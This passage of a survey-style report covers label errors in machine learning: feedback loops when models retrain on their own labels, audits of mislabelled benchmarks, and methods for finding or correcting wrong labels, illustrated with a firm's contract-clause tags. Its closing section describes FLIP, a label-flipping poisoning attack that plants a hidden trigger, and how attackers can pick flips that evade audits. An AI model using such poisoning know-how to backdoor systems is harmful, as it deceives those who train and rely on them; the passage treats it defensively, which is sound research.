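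The second task was to describe photographs of activities such as cooking. In the categories the researchers followed, people had labelled about 70% of the subjects as female. The first model labelled 90% as female, so δ was already about 20 points, and even a factor of 2 put the limit above 100%. After 16 rounds, the share was 95% when the model supplied half the new labels and 97% when it supplied 80% of them. The loop was unstable, but most of the bias was present before any feedback. In categories where most subjects were male, the bias grew towards male labels instead.

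In the third task, the language model GPT-2 completed sentences and generated 80% of each new batch. Nucleus sampling picks words at random from the more likely ones, while beam search looks for the most probable sentence. The researchers counted toxic completions and also counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text.

| Method | Toxic completions, first model | After 13 rounds | Quotation marks per completion, first model | After 13 rounds |
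|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 11.5% | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Sampling was fairly stable on both measures. The growth in quotation marks under beam search exceeded the calculated limit. This does not contradict the theorem, because the researchers estimated δ from the first model alone, and later models may have a different value. Training for five times as many epochs, until the model had nearly memorized its data, reduced the final count from 5.7 to 0.8. But the longer training also made the model far worse at predicting new text, so it is more useful as a test of the explanation than as a practical remedy.

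### When predictions are better than the given labels

When a model relabels a group of similar examples with the most likely label, the minority label disappears. This is harmful if the minority label is genuine, as with the doctors, but helpful if it comes from random mistakes. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) showed in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* that a model can improve by replacing its noisy training labels with its own predictions and training again.

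Retraining on the model's own labels works only when the classes lie well apart. Random flips then leave many wrong labels far from the boundary, where the first model still predicts the true class. Its predictions correct these labels, so the second model learns from a cleaner set. In a simulation with 300 examples and 40% of the labels flipped, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.7%. With the classes closer together, accuracy was 68% both before and after retraining.

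Their proof covers a linear classifier, two separable classes, and labels flipped at random at a rate p not far below one half. The rate at which the first model's error can fall as data grows depends on (1 − 2p)², the same factor that determines how many more examples random flips require in Angluin and Laird's formula. After retraining, the factor is close to 1 − 2p. At a flip rate of 45%, the two factors are 0.01 and 0.1. The first model also needs enough examples to become more accurate than its labels.

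In their experiments, Das and colleagues randomised labels to keep them private. They compared retraining a model on all its predictions with retraining it only on examples where its prediction matched the given label.

| Data | Given labels that were correct | First model's accuracy | Retrained on all predictions | Retrained on matching labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.6% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
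| CIFAR-10 | 76.7% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.4% | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 59.5% |
| AG News, four topics | 35.5% | 69.2% | 75.6% | 81.0% |

Retraining on only the matching labels gave the highest accuracy in every comparison, although they were often a small part of the data. In the first row, they covered about 31% of the images, but 76% of them were correct. Cleaner labels may not explain the whole gain. In the fourth row, the predictions on the training images were 66.5% accurate, slightly below the given labels, yet retraining on all of the predictions still raised accuracy by 1.2 points.

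Das and colleagues used clean validation examples to decide when to stop training. Without those examples, a larger network trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 gained 4 points from retraining on matching labels, instead of 6, and started from a much lower accuracy. A model that has memorized wrong labels predicts them again, so retraining corrects fewer of them.

The gain was also smaller when the wrong labels came from human mistakes rather than random noise. On CIFAR-100 images labelled by people, retraining on matching labels raised accuracy from 55.5% to 57.7%. With random noise and almost the same starting accuracy (fourth row), it raised accuracy by 3.7 points.

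### What decides between repair and amplification

Retraining on a model's own labels is most likely to help when the errors in the original labels are scattered at random. But if a script has mistagged 600 of 1,000 similar indemnity clauses, a model that follows the majority replaces the 400 correct tags with wrong ones. Keeping only the clauses where the model's label matches the original doesn't help, because it retains the 600 mistagged clauses and discards the 400 correct ones.

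A single wrong label can lead to others if it moves the boundary far enough. In the example of eight clauses, mistagging the indemnity that scored 10 moved the boundary to 4.75. If the firm retags all eight clauses with that model and fits the line again, that indemnity regains its correct tag, but the other three indemnities are now mistagged and the boundary moves to 8.55. A further round changes nothing, because the predictions now agree with the tags.

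Errors inherited from an automatic annotator are often systematic. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared a language model's mistakes with those of a smaller model trained on its labels. About 79% of the names the smaller model missed were in places where the language model had also erred. The figure was 55% for names given the wrong type, an error closer to putting a clause in the wrong category.

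The effect of retraining also depends on the accuracy of the first model, and a more accurate model does not always gain more. In *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated retraining with two classes and randomly flipped labels. They proved that retraining improves a sufficiently poor first model and showed that it can make a good one worse. In their worked example, a weak model's accuracy rose and a strong model's fell towards the same level. A firm with a good classifier therefore has less to gain from relabelling its archive and risks making the classifier worse.

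They also showed that the best way to combine a given label with a prediction is to weigh them as separate evidence. For example, a model might give odds of 9 to 1 that a clause is indemnity when the clause is tagged "assignment". At a flip rate of 20%, the tag is 4 to 1 evidence against indemnity, which leaves a 69% probability of indemnity. At 45%, the tag is weak evidence, and the probability is 88%. The next model trains on these probabilities as graded labels. The table shows average accuracy over three runs with 45% of the labels flipped.

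| Task | First model | All predictions, 10 rounds | Matching labels, 10 rounds | Weighted combination, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 64.6% | 68.1% | 70.0% | 71.4% |
| Pho or ramen in photographs | 58.1% | 62.6% | 64.9% | 76.6% |

After one round, the weighted combination performed worst of the three methods on both tasks, so its advantage came from repeated rounds. It also requires a flip rate as input, and the theory does not cover pair noise.

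Fresh human labels can break a loop sustained by the model's own labels, but only if they cover the examples the model gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated search for the best experimental conditions, in which the model had wrongly ranked one region above another. Ten correct observations at random locations fixed the ranking in none of 19 runs, while five from the neglected region fixed it in all 19. The researchers already knew where the mistake was, and a firm usually doesn't. But if most unchecked indemnities are filed under "assignment", a lawyer will find more of them by sampling assignments than by sampling the whole archive at random.

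### Newer results over several rounds

Pseudo-labels are labels that a model assigns and training then treats as given. When they help, most of the benefit tends to come in the early rounds of retraining. In *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization* (2026), a model that labelled its own training data reached 70.06% accuracy after one round, 70.59% after two and 70.65% after three, and further rounds added nothing. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) used a language model to label items in a network, such as linked documents. A second model was retrained in rounds and overwrote labels that conflicted with its predictions if neighbouring items gave enough support. The first round made 83% to 98% of all corrections, and the labels settled within two to four rounds. The process improved the labels overall in nine of ten settings.

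Retraining only on the labels a model is most confident in can keep it accurate for longer. In *Beyond the Golden Teacher* (2026), a language model and a graph network labelled examples for each other. The accuracy of each model's most confident 10% of labels rose over the rounds and stayed between 80% and 99%. This range excludes the other 90% of labels, which are more likely to include rare or ambiguous examples.

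Pseudo-labels can also deteriorate quickly. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models on progressively larger problems that they had labelled themselves. When the task was to find the longest run in a sequence, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 87.1% to 54.9%. Labels composed from smaller steps stayed above 96% accurate when the researchers also filtered them. The problems grew harder each round, so the decline does not reflect only the effect of training on self-made labels.

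Unchecked label errors can multiply when developers generate new examples from old ones. *LoopTool* (2025) describes a system that teaches a language model to call software tools and writes variants of the examples the model got wrong. Removing the step that verifies and corrects labels lowered accuracy significantly, because the variants could inherit the original error.

The outcome also depends on whether developers update the same model or start again. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained language models repeatedly on synthetic text and measured how unequally they recognised the occupations of men and women. The gap reached 20.37 when each round updated the same model and 18.34 under a milder procedure that regenerated the text in each round. It widened even when the models became better at predicting text, so a general quality score would not have revealed it.

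*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own outputs mostly left its traits unchanged or weakened them. Traits could strengthen when the researchers instead trained the model to prefer its predecessor's replies to those of the initial model, which by design pushes the model in one direction. This effect disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model.

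Training a new model from scratch is not enough to stop errors from building up if the old model's labels stay in the training data. Taori and Hashimoto trained a new model in every round of their photograph experiment, yet the share of subjects labelled female rose to at least 95%.

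## Wrong labels found in real datasets and working systems

Researchers created most of the wrong labels in the experiments described so far. Auditors who look for wrong labels already present in data that people use have published rates from 0.15% to more than 40%, depending on the task, what counts as an error and how thoroughly they searched.

### Ten test sets in 2021

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched the test data of ten image, text and audio collections for wrong labels. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used an algorithm called confident learning to flag labels that conflicted with the predictions of a model that had not trained on those examples. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged each flagged example. They counted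 a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. The table gives eight of the ten results.

| Test data | Flagged labels checked | Found wrong | Estimated share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet, photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw, sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
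| 20news, forum posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon, product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |

For QuickDraw and Amazon, the workers checked a random sample of the flagged labels, and the researchers scaled up the result. The average label error rate across all ten datasets was 3.3%. The model often flagged correct labels, most often on MNIST, where the workers judged 85 of the 100 flagged labels to be correct.

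The rates are lower bounds, because the workers never saw the unflagged examples. To estimate how many errors the search missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, roughly one flagged and one unflagged from each class. They spent 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' 5, and found a problem with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the pictures were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues put ImageNet's real error rate closer to 20% than 6%.

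About half of that 20% is pictures that fit two labels, such as a hamster in a cup. Weighting the experts' figures by the size of the two groups gives about 9% of pictures whose given label doesn't fit at all. An auditor of a contract archive would likewise have to decide whether a clause containing both an indemnity and a cap on liability is mislabelled if its label covers only one of them, and that decision could double the reported error rate.

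### Audits of harder tasks and of labels made with language models

Recent audits report much higher error rates, partly because the labels are harder to get right. The two collections in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) pair English sentences with formulas in formal logic, where one misplaced symbol can change the meaning. Human reviewers examined 275 examples from one collection and 100 from the other, and found annotation errors in about 42% of each sample. Language models scored 11 to 23 points higher when graded against corrected answers, so annotation errors accounted for a good part of their apparent mistakes.

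MedCalc is a test of medical calculations whose developers used a language model to help produce the answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit in which five independent copies of an AI agent examined the 1,047 test answers and flagged 279 (26.6%) as likely errors. Some answers used wrong facts from the patient's record, some combined the facts incorrectly, and some questions had no possible answer.

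Reviewers agreed with the agent in all seven cases they checked. That would not be surprising even if the agent were right only two thirds of the time. At that rate, the flagged answers that were actually wrong would make up about 18% of the test. The 26.6% figure also excludes errors the agent missed.

A detector's mistakes can be corrected for if someone has measured them against human judgement:

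estimated error rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here the detection rate is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct labels that it flags. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) applies this formula to image benchmarks, using one person's blind check of the labels to calibrate two AI judges. On part of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, the judges had a detection rate of 65% and a false alarm rate of zero, after an adjustment for that person's mistakes. At those rates, if the judges flag about 31% of the labels, an estimated 47% are wrong.

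On another benchmark, ImageNet-A, the judges flagged only one of the 14 labels that the annotator considered wrong. This shrinks the denominator to 0.06, so a change of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by about 17 points, which makes the estimate useless. A firm that has a language model audit its clause tags would also need to check some of the unflagged tags to calculate the detection rate.

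The high rate on ImageNet-Hard also comes from the way developers often build difficult tests. They keep the examples that existing models appear to get wrong, which include mislabelled examples that the models answered correctly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clauses have wrong tags, and a model identifies the true type of 90% of clauses in both the correctly and wrongly tagged groups. It makes mistakes on 95 correctly tagged clauses and disagrees with at least 45 of the wrong tags. In a test made from these 140 or more clauses, at least 32% of the tags are wrong, compared with 5% in the original set.

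### Choosing a model with a faulty test

Random label errors in a test set usually don't change how models rank, but systematic errors can reverse the ranking, because a model that has learned the annotators' mistake is scored as correct when it repeats it.

Suppose the firm compares two models on 100 indemnity clauses. Annotators mislabelled 30 of them "assignment" because those clauses mention successors and assigns. Model A learned the same error from similar tags in its training data, while model B mostly did not.

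| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Filed as indemnity, of the 70 correctly tagged clauses | 65 | 60 |
| Filed as indemnity, of the 30 mistagged clauses | 0 | 27 |
| Score on the given tags | 95% | 63% |
| True recall | 65% | 87% |

The firm would choose model A and miss 35 of every 100 indemnities instead of 13.

Northcutt and colleagues tested whether wrong test labels change the ranking of 34 published ImageNet models. Removing the wrong labels from the whole test set barely changed the ranking. But on the mislabelled pictures alone, correcting the labels moved the large network NASNet from first to 29th and the small network ResNet-18 from last to first. The researchers then discarded correctly labelled pictures at random to imitate a noisier test set. Once pictures with a corrected label rose from 2.9% to 9% of the test set, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

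"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" suggests that large models reproduce systematic labelling errors more faithfully than small ones, but it does not establish the cause. The method of finding errors may have contributed to the result. The comparison included a picture only if workers agreed with the class predicted by the model that flagged it, which for ImageNet was a ResNet-50. This gave similar networks an advantage, and a ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels. The experiment is stronger evidence that correcting labels can change a ranking than that small models are safer.

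### Recorded human mistakes

Researchers studying label errors need to know which labels are wrong, but real datasets rarely record this. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* introduced CIFAR-10N, a dataset in which three online workers relabelled each CIFAR-10 training picture. Researchers can identify the workers' errors by comparing the new labels with the original ones, which are reliable and serve as the truth.

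A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three workers' labels lowered the error rate to 9.03%, while deliberately choosing a wrong label wherever any worker gave one raised it to 40.21%. The same labels can therefore produce a fairly clean dataset or a very noisy one, depending on how developers combine them.

The three rates also show that the workers tended to make mistakes on the same pictures. If their errors had been independent, about 45% of the pictures would have had at least one wrong label instead of 40%, and at most 8.6% would have had two or more. A majority vote would then have removed slightly more errors than it did. Hiring a third annotator helps less when a clause is confusing than when an annotator is careless, because the same wording can mislead all three.

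To separate the effect of hard-to-label pictures from that of easily confused classes, the researchers counted how often workers called a cat a dog, a truck a car and so on, then made synthetic labels by flipping labels at random at the same rates. Both datasets contained the same share of each confusion, but the synthetic errors were not concentrated on particular pictures as the human errors were. Models found the human errors harder to learn from. The damage therefore depends partly on which pictures are mislabelled, which a transition matrix does not record. Das and colleagues' smaller gain from retraining on human-labelled pictures fits this result.

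### How contract collections get their labels

Law students labelled the 510 contracts in *CUAD* after 70 to 100 hours of training, using more than 100 pages of rules. They marked the passages belonging to 41 categories, which produced 13,101 labelled clauses. Then they searched for keywords to find clauses they had missed, and compared the clauses within each category to spot misplaced ones. Experienced lawyers reviewed the results. Finally, an AI contract-review tool listed further passages that seemed to fit a category, and the team added the correct ones until almost all the remaining suggestions were wrong. Counting these checks, at least four people looked at every page, and the developers value the work at more than $2 million.

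Careless mistakes should be rare after so many checks, but shared mistakes could survive them. All the annotators followed the same rules, so a badly drawn boundary between two categories would affect every contract in the same way. Training also treats every unmarked passage as irrelevant, so a clause that everyone overlooked is labelled wrongly. Keyword searches and an AI tool recover clauses with familiar wording most easily, so clauses with unusual wording are the most likely to remain unmarked.

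*CUAD* has categories for restrictions on assigning a contract, transfers of intellectual property and changes of control, but none for indemnities. It therefore cannot show how often people confuse indemnities with assignments. Its developers also warn that some of the marked sentences may belong to a different category.

In *LEDGAR*, Tuggener, von Däniken and colleagues (2020) labelled contract provisions without annotators. They downloaded 117,578 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and wrote software to find paragraphs that open with a bold or underlined heading. The heading became the label and the remaining text became the example. After removing duplicates, merging singular and plural headings, and dropping rare or peculiar ones, they had 846,274 provisions with 12,608 different labels.

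This method uses whatever heading the drafter chose as the label. A paragraph headed "Assignment" is labelled only as assignment, even if it requires a party that transfers the contract to indemnify the other side for any resulting loss. Drafters also use different headings for the same subject. Tuggener and colleagues found "withholding taxes", "withholding of tax" and "tax withholding" as separate labels, and clauses headed "Indemnity" and "Indemnification" could be divided in the same way. About 16% of the provisions have more than one label, usually from a combined heading. But *LegalPro-BERT* uses a smaller version, with 80,000 paragraphs in 100 classes, that allows only one label per paragraph, so a paragraph on two subjects is labelled with only one of them.

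The researchers give no error rate for these labels, but they tested how well the labels transfer to other contracts, using non-disclosure agreements that three legal professionals had annotated sentence by sentence. A logistic regression trained on the professionals' annotations reached an F1 score of 0.76, pooled over all labels, while one trained on LEDGAR reached 0.48. This gap of 0.28 doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because the two sources used some label names, such as "data security", for different content, and the sentences were much shorter than LEDGAR's paragraphs.

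### The same number of errors in a small class

The thirteen most common labels in LEDGAR include "Assignments", "Assigns" and "Successors", but none for indemnities. *LegalPro-BERT* lists 1,730 assignments and 347 indemnities, so the same number of wrong labels would affect about five times as large a share of the indemnities as of the assignments.

| Clauses given the other class's label | Flip rate if all are indemnities | Flip rate if all are assignments |
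|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 28.8% | 5.8% |
| 174 | 50.1% | 10.1% |

With 100 indemnities mistagged as assignments, the theory of pair noise predicts that an ideal learner would label a clause an indemnity only if it put the probability at 70% or more. If 100 assignments were mistagged as indemnities instead, the threshold for labelling a clause an assignment would rise only to 53%. With 174 indemnities mistagged, wrong tags outnumber correct ones in that class, while the same number of errors among the assignments would leave nine tenths of them correctly tagged.

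A general audit could easily overlook errors on this scale. If 100 of 80,000 clauses are mistagged indemnities, auditors who check 1,000 clauses at random will find about one of them on average, and nearly three times in ten they will find none. They would report an error rate of about 0.1% and might reasonably conclude that the archive is very well labelled.

The indemnity example is weakest on how often real clause labels are wrong. The datasets described here show how such errors could arise, but the estimates of damage come from experiments on digits, photographs, reviews and short messages.

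### Labels that arrive while a system is in use

Some working systems take labels from outside their development teams. A spam filter can learn from users who mark messages as junk or wanted, and a malware detector can learn from verdicts that an outside service collects on suspicious files. A spammer who controls many accounts could poison the labels by marking spam as wanted. An attacker could also upload altered files to the malware service and let its scanners assign the verdicts, but this would be an attack on the inputs, even if some of the verdicts were wrong.

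A large number of false reports proves that somebody tried to influence the filter. To show that the reports damaged it, the operator would have to show that they entered the training data and that the resulting model did worse on a trusted test set than a model trained without them. To show that the damage lasted, the operator would also have to show that the difference persisted through later rounds of retraining, since models can recover, as those tested by Tolpegin and colleagues did.

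Intent is harder to establish, because an accidental wrong label looks the same as a deliberate one. Even a pattern in the errors doesn't prove intent. If every indemnity for one insurer is tagged "assignment", someone may have targeted that client, or the import script may have failed on the client's template. The firm would need other evidence, such as a record of who changed the tags and when.

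To measure the damage, an operator also needs the same model trained on correct labels, which is seldom available. Comparing recall before and after the errors arrived is a poor substitute, since the contracts may have changed too. The firm could correct the archive and retrain, but comparing one run on the original labels with one on the corrected labels might mislead it, because results can vary widely with the random seed, as they did for Llama-2.

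Known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Users notice a filter that suddenly lets everything through, but may never notice one that fails for a single sender. Similarly, an automated search for wrong labels flags labels that differ from a model's predictions, so it can miss errors that the model has learned to reproduce. Reviewers can estimate how many such errors remain by checking a random sample of unflagged labels, as they did for ImageNet. No comparable sample exists for unnoticed attacks on working systems.

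## Trials of finding, correcting and tolerating wrong labels

A firm that suspects its archive contains wrong labels can search for them or train in a way that tolerates them. In trials, most search methods are good at finding scattered mistakes, but they do less well with mistakes that follow a consistent pattern, and worse still with mistakes that an attacker has placed.

### Confident learning

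Confident learning, the method used in the 2021 audit of test sets, compares each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that example. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a version that works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

Suppose the archive holds 500 indemnity clauses and 1,000 assignment clauses, and a script has tagged 100 of the indemnity clauses "assignment". The firm then has 400 clauses tagged "indemnity" and 1,100 tagged "assignment".

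The firm first splits the archive into, say, four folds. It trains a model on three, applies it to the fourth, and repeats this until every clause has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it, because a model trained on the clause might have memorized its tag.

Next comes a threshold for each class, which is the average probability that the models give to a tag on the clauses that carry it:

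t(j) = average of p(j) over all clauses tagged j

Suppose the models give true indemnities an average indemnity probability of 0.76 and true assignments an average assignment probability of 0.97. The indemnity threshold is then 0.76. The assignment threshold is (1,000 × 0.97 + 100 × 0.24) / 1,100, or about 0.90, because the mistagged clauses lower the average.

A clause counts as a likely indemnity if its indemnity probability reaches the indemnity threshold, and likewise for assignments. A clause that reaches both thresholds counts as the type with the higher probability, and one that reaches neither isn't counted. The result is a table of given tags against likely types, shown here with invented numbers.

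| Given tag | Likely indemnity | Likely assignment | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity (400) | 240 | 4 | 156 |
| Assignment (1,100) | 65 | 935 | 100 |

The tag differs from the likely type for 69 clauses. If 60 of them are mistagged indemnities and the other nine have correct tags, a lawyer who reviews all 69 leaves the class with 460 correct tags and 40 wrong ones. Removing them without review costs less but leaves only 396 correct tags and the same 40 wrong ones, a difference that matters most in a rare class.

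The method also estimates the total number of errors by scaling up each row to include the uncounted clauses. Here it gives about 72 indemnities tagged as assignments, which is too low because indemnities reach their threshold less often than assignments do. The imbalance between 65 and 4 is still a clue that the errors go in one direction, as they would if a faulty script had caused them. In ImageNet, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled with the broader class "projectile".

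Separate thresholds can help even when wrong tags outnumber correct ones. If the script mistags 300 of the 500 indemnities as assignments, a well-calibrated model gives an indemnity clause a probability of about 0.4 for "indemnity" and 0.6 for "assignment". Choosing the more probable class would confirm every wrong tag. But the indemnity threshold is now about 0.4 and the assignment threshold is about 0.88, so many of the mistagged clauses count as likely indemnities.

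This reasoning assumes that every clause in a class is equally likely to be mistagged. In the earlier example of 1,000 indemnities, annotators mistagged 60 of the 100 that mention "successors and assigns". The model gives those 100 clauses an indemnity probability of 0.4, far below the threshold of about 0.93, so confident learning misses all 60 errors.

Rare types are a further problem because, with 20 examples and four folds, each model trains on only about 15, and BERT needed about 25 before it predicted a new type of name at all. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged on CIFAR-10 did not match the ones people recognised, which is some evidence against removing labels without review.

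### Small losses, near neighbours and flip tables

Small-loss selection relies on networks fitting most correct labels before random wrong ones, so the wrong ones tend to have larger losses early in training. Developers who expect 20% of the labels to be wrong can train on the 80% of examples with the smallest losses.

Loss becomes less reliable for finding wrong labels as the network memorizes them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using the noisiest label set of CIFAR-10N, in which 40% of labels are wrong. A random wrong label had a larger loss than a random correct one 98% of the time after two epochs, but 76% of the time after forty.

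When errors follow a pattern, the selection can discard correct tags before wrong ones. For the "successors and assigns" clauses, a wrong tag has a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and a correct tag −ln 0.4, or 0.92, so the firm would discard the 40 correct tags first. It would also tend to discard correct tags on unusually drafted indemnities, since those are hard for the model to predict.

Neighbour relabelling compares each training example with similar ones instead of using its loss. The version by Paudice and colleagues finds the example's k nearest neighbours and gives it their most common label if the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold. This works best on flipped labels far from the decision boundary, where most neighbours still have correct labels.

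When an attacker had flipped 20% of the labels, relabelling brought the classifier's error back to about its level with clean labels on breast cancer records and spam, and to very slightly above that level on handwritten digits. With no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels. The training sets were tiny, and the researchers chose k using 100 validation examples that the attacker could not tamper with.

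Relabelling can erase a small class. If the archive has only five clauses of some type and k is ten, each has at most four neighbours of its own type and at least six of other types. If those six share a label, they outvote the correct one. Relabelling can also miss a consistent error. If someone tags all 30 of an insurer's indemnities as assignments, those clauses' nearest neighbours are mostly one another, so most of the votes go to the wrong label. Paudice and colleagues likewise expect that coordinated label flips with a single aim would need more advanced detection.

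Loss correction keeps every label and changes how training scores it. Developers supply the transition matrix T, the table of flip probabilities. The model predicts the true type, and the matrix turns this into a prediction of the tag:

p(tag j) = Σ p(type i) · T(i, j)

Suppose 30% of indemnities are tagged "assignment". If the model gives a clause a 90% probability of being an indemnity and a 10% probability of being an assignment, the predicted probability of an "assignment" tag is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.37. The loss for that tag falls from 2.3 to 1.0. With enough data, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true proportions of each type, so it can give a clear indemnity a probability near 100% even though 30% of indemnities are mistagged.

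A wrong matrix introduces new errors. If the firm assumes a 30% flip rate and the true rate is zero, the correction will raise the estimated indemnity probability for a kind of clause from the true 40% to 57% (0.4 / 0.7), and the model will switch to classifying such clauses as indemnities. The rate for a rare class is hard to estimate. If 4 of 20 checked indemnities have wrong tags, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%. A single rate per class also can't describe errors that depend on wording. The flip rate across the 1,000 indemnities above is 10%, and correcting for it raises the indemnity probability of the "successors and assigns" clauses only from 0.4 to 0.44, so the model still classifies them as assignments.

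*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods for label noise typically assume one fixed matrix of label-error probabilities and need either clean validation data or strong assumptions about the errors. Early stopping and early-learning regularization need neither, but they can't undo a pattern the model learns early.

### An audit that needs no clean labels

Li and colleagues looked for a signal that remains after the network has memorized its training labels. For each training example, their program computes the gradient in the last four blocks of the trained network, takes absolute values and scales them to add up to one. This removes the gradient's overall size, which shrinks once the network has fitted a label, and leaves the pattern of weights that the example would change.

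The pattern depends on both the example's content and its label. A cat labelled "dog" combines the internal activity of a cat with the error signal of the label "dog", so its pattern resembles neither the average dog's nor the average cat's. The program finds the other class whose average pattern is closest, recomputes the gradient with that label, and flags the example if the new label fits better than the original.

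The researchers then deleted the flagged examples and retrained. The table shows test accuracy for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, averaged over five runs. Random and large-loss removal deleted the same number of examples as the gradient audit, while confident learning deleted every example it flagged.

| Training labels | No removal | Random removal | Largest losses removed | Confident learning | Gradient audit |
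|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9% wrong) | 94.6% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels (40% wrong) | 72.1% | 73.0% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100, human labels (40% wrong) | 68.9% | 68.9% | 73.0% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise (60% wrong) | 48.1% | 49.9% | 75.5% | 94.0% | 94.7% |

On the worst human labels, the gradient audit removed 29.8% of the training set, and 97.5% of the removed labels were wrong. Accuracy was still about 9 points below the 98.4% that the same network reached on clean labels. Confident learning did slightly better on all three sets of human labels but required training four extra models. On clean data, the gradient audit removed very little and changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

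The audit had a clearer advantage under pair noise. Li and colleagues gave 40% of the images in certain CIFAR-10 classes the label of a similar class, such as "automobile" for trucks. About 96% of the labels the gradient audit flagged were wrong, compared with 77% for confident learning. On CIFAR-100, where they did this to every class, the figures were 95% and 56%. They did not report retraining on these labels, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

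The evidence is weaker for data like the firm's. On news articles with 37% wrong labels, the audit of a fully trained RoBERTa flagged only about 1% of the examples. The researchers did not retrain any text model after removing examples. The audit also needs enough examples in each class to compute a reliable average. On CIFAR-100's human labels, about 50 examples per class gave nearly the same ranking as the full dataset, but about five per class gave a clearly worse one.

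### Audits under deliberate poisoning

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* tested whether an audit can stop FLIP, an attack that plants a hidden trigger by changing only labels. With 1,500 wrong labels among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack made a network classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer. Another version made a network classify 94.7% of dogs with the trigger as cats.

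The experiment ran the same neighbour audit with different image features. The audit scored each label by the share of nearby images with a different label. With features from the poisoned network, it ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one 55% of the time in the dog attack, barely better than chance. With features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never trained on these labels, it did so 97% of the time. The poisoned network had learned to place the mislabelled images near the attacker's class, so their neighbours' labels tended to match the wrong labels.

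A second audit compared each image with the average features of every class. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after deletion and retraining. SPECTRE, which searches the poisoned network's own features, deleted 10,000 images. The other three methods used DINOv2 features and deleted just under 3,000 each.

| Defence | Truck classified as deer | Dog classified as cat |
|---|---|---|
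| None | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 1.0% | 51.3% |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Comparison with neighbours | 8.6% | 53.6% |
| Comparison with class averages | 0.2% | 25.7% |

Confident learning worked well on human labelling mistakes, but it left the trigger working at least half the time. In the truck attack, ordinary accuracy rose from 89.5% to 91.5% afterwards, so someone checking only accuracy could have thought the cleaning had succeeded.

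Random labelling errors are easier to deal with than a planted trigger, because correct labels can outweigh the few errors that an audit misses, whereas clean images don't counteract a trigger. In the dog attack, the comparison with class averages caught about 68% of the wrong labels. The roughly 480 it missed were enough for the trigger to work on about a quarter of the dogs, compared with 6% for a network trained on clean labels.

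The similarity of the two classes seems to matter too. In the dog and cat pair, 265 dog images could be relabelled "cat" without disagreeing with most of their neighbours, but no truck image could be relabelled "deer" in this way. Two other pairs also had such images, and about a quarter of the attack survived in those too. Only one tested pair had none, so the link is tentative. For the firm, it suggests that an attacker could hide more flipped labels among indemnities that already read like assignments.

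An attacker who knows the audit can choose label flips that it will miss. Against such an attacker, the comparison with class averages caught only 1.4% of the wrong labels in the dog attack, while the cruder neighbour audit caught 58.5% of them. But when each audit deleted 5% of the data, the retrained models were almost equally vulnerable, with the trigger working on 22% of dogs after one audit and 24% after the other. Deletion had lowered the trigger's success rate by only 4 or 5 points, so having to hide the flips appears to have weakened the attack more than the audits did.

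All these results come from CIFAR-10 and one kind of network. DINOv2 also handles such pictures very well without further training, and a public language model may not separate contract clauses as cleanly. Still, the firm could compare clauses using a model never trained on its tags, which would keep wrong tags from distorting the comparison.

### Votes that a few flips cannot change

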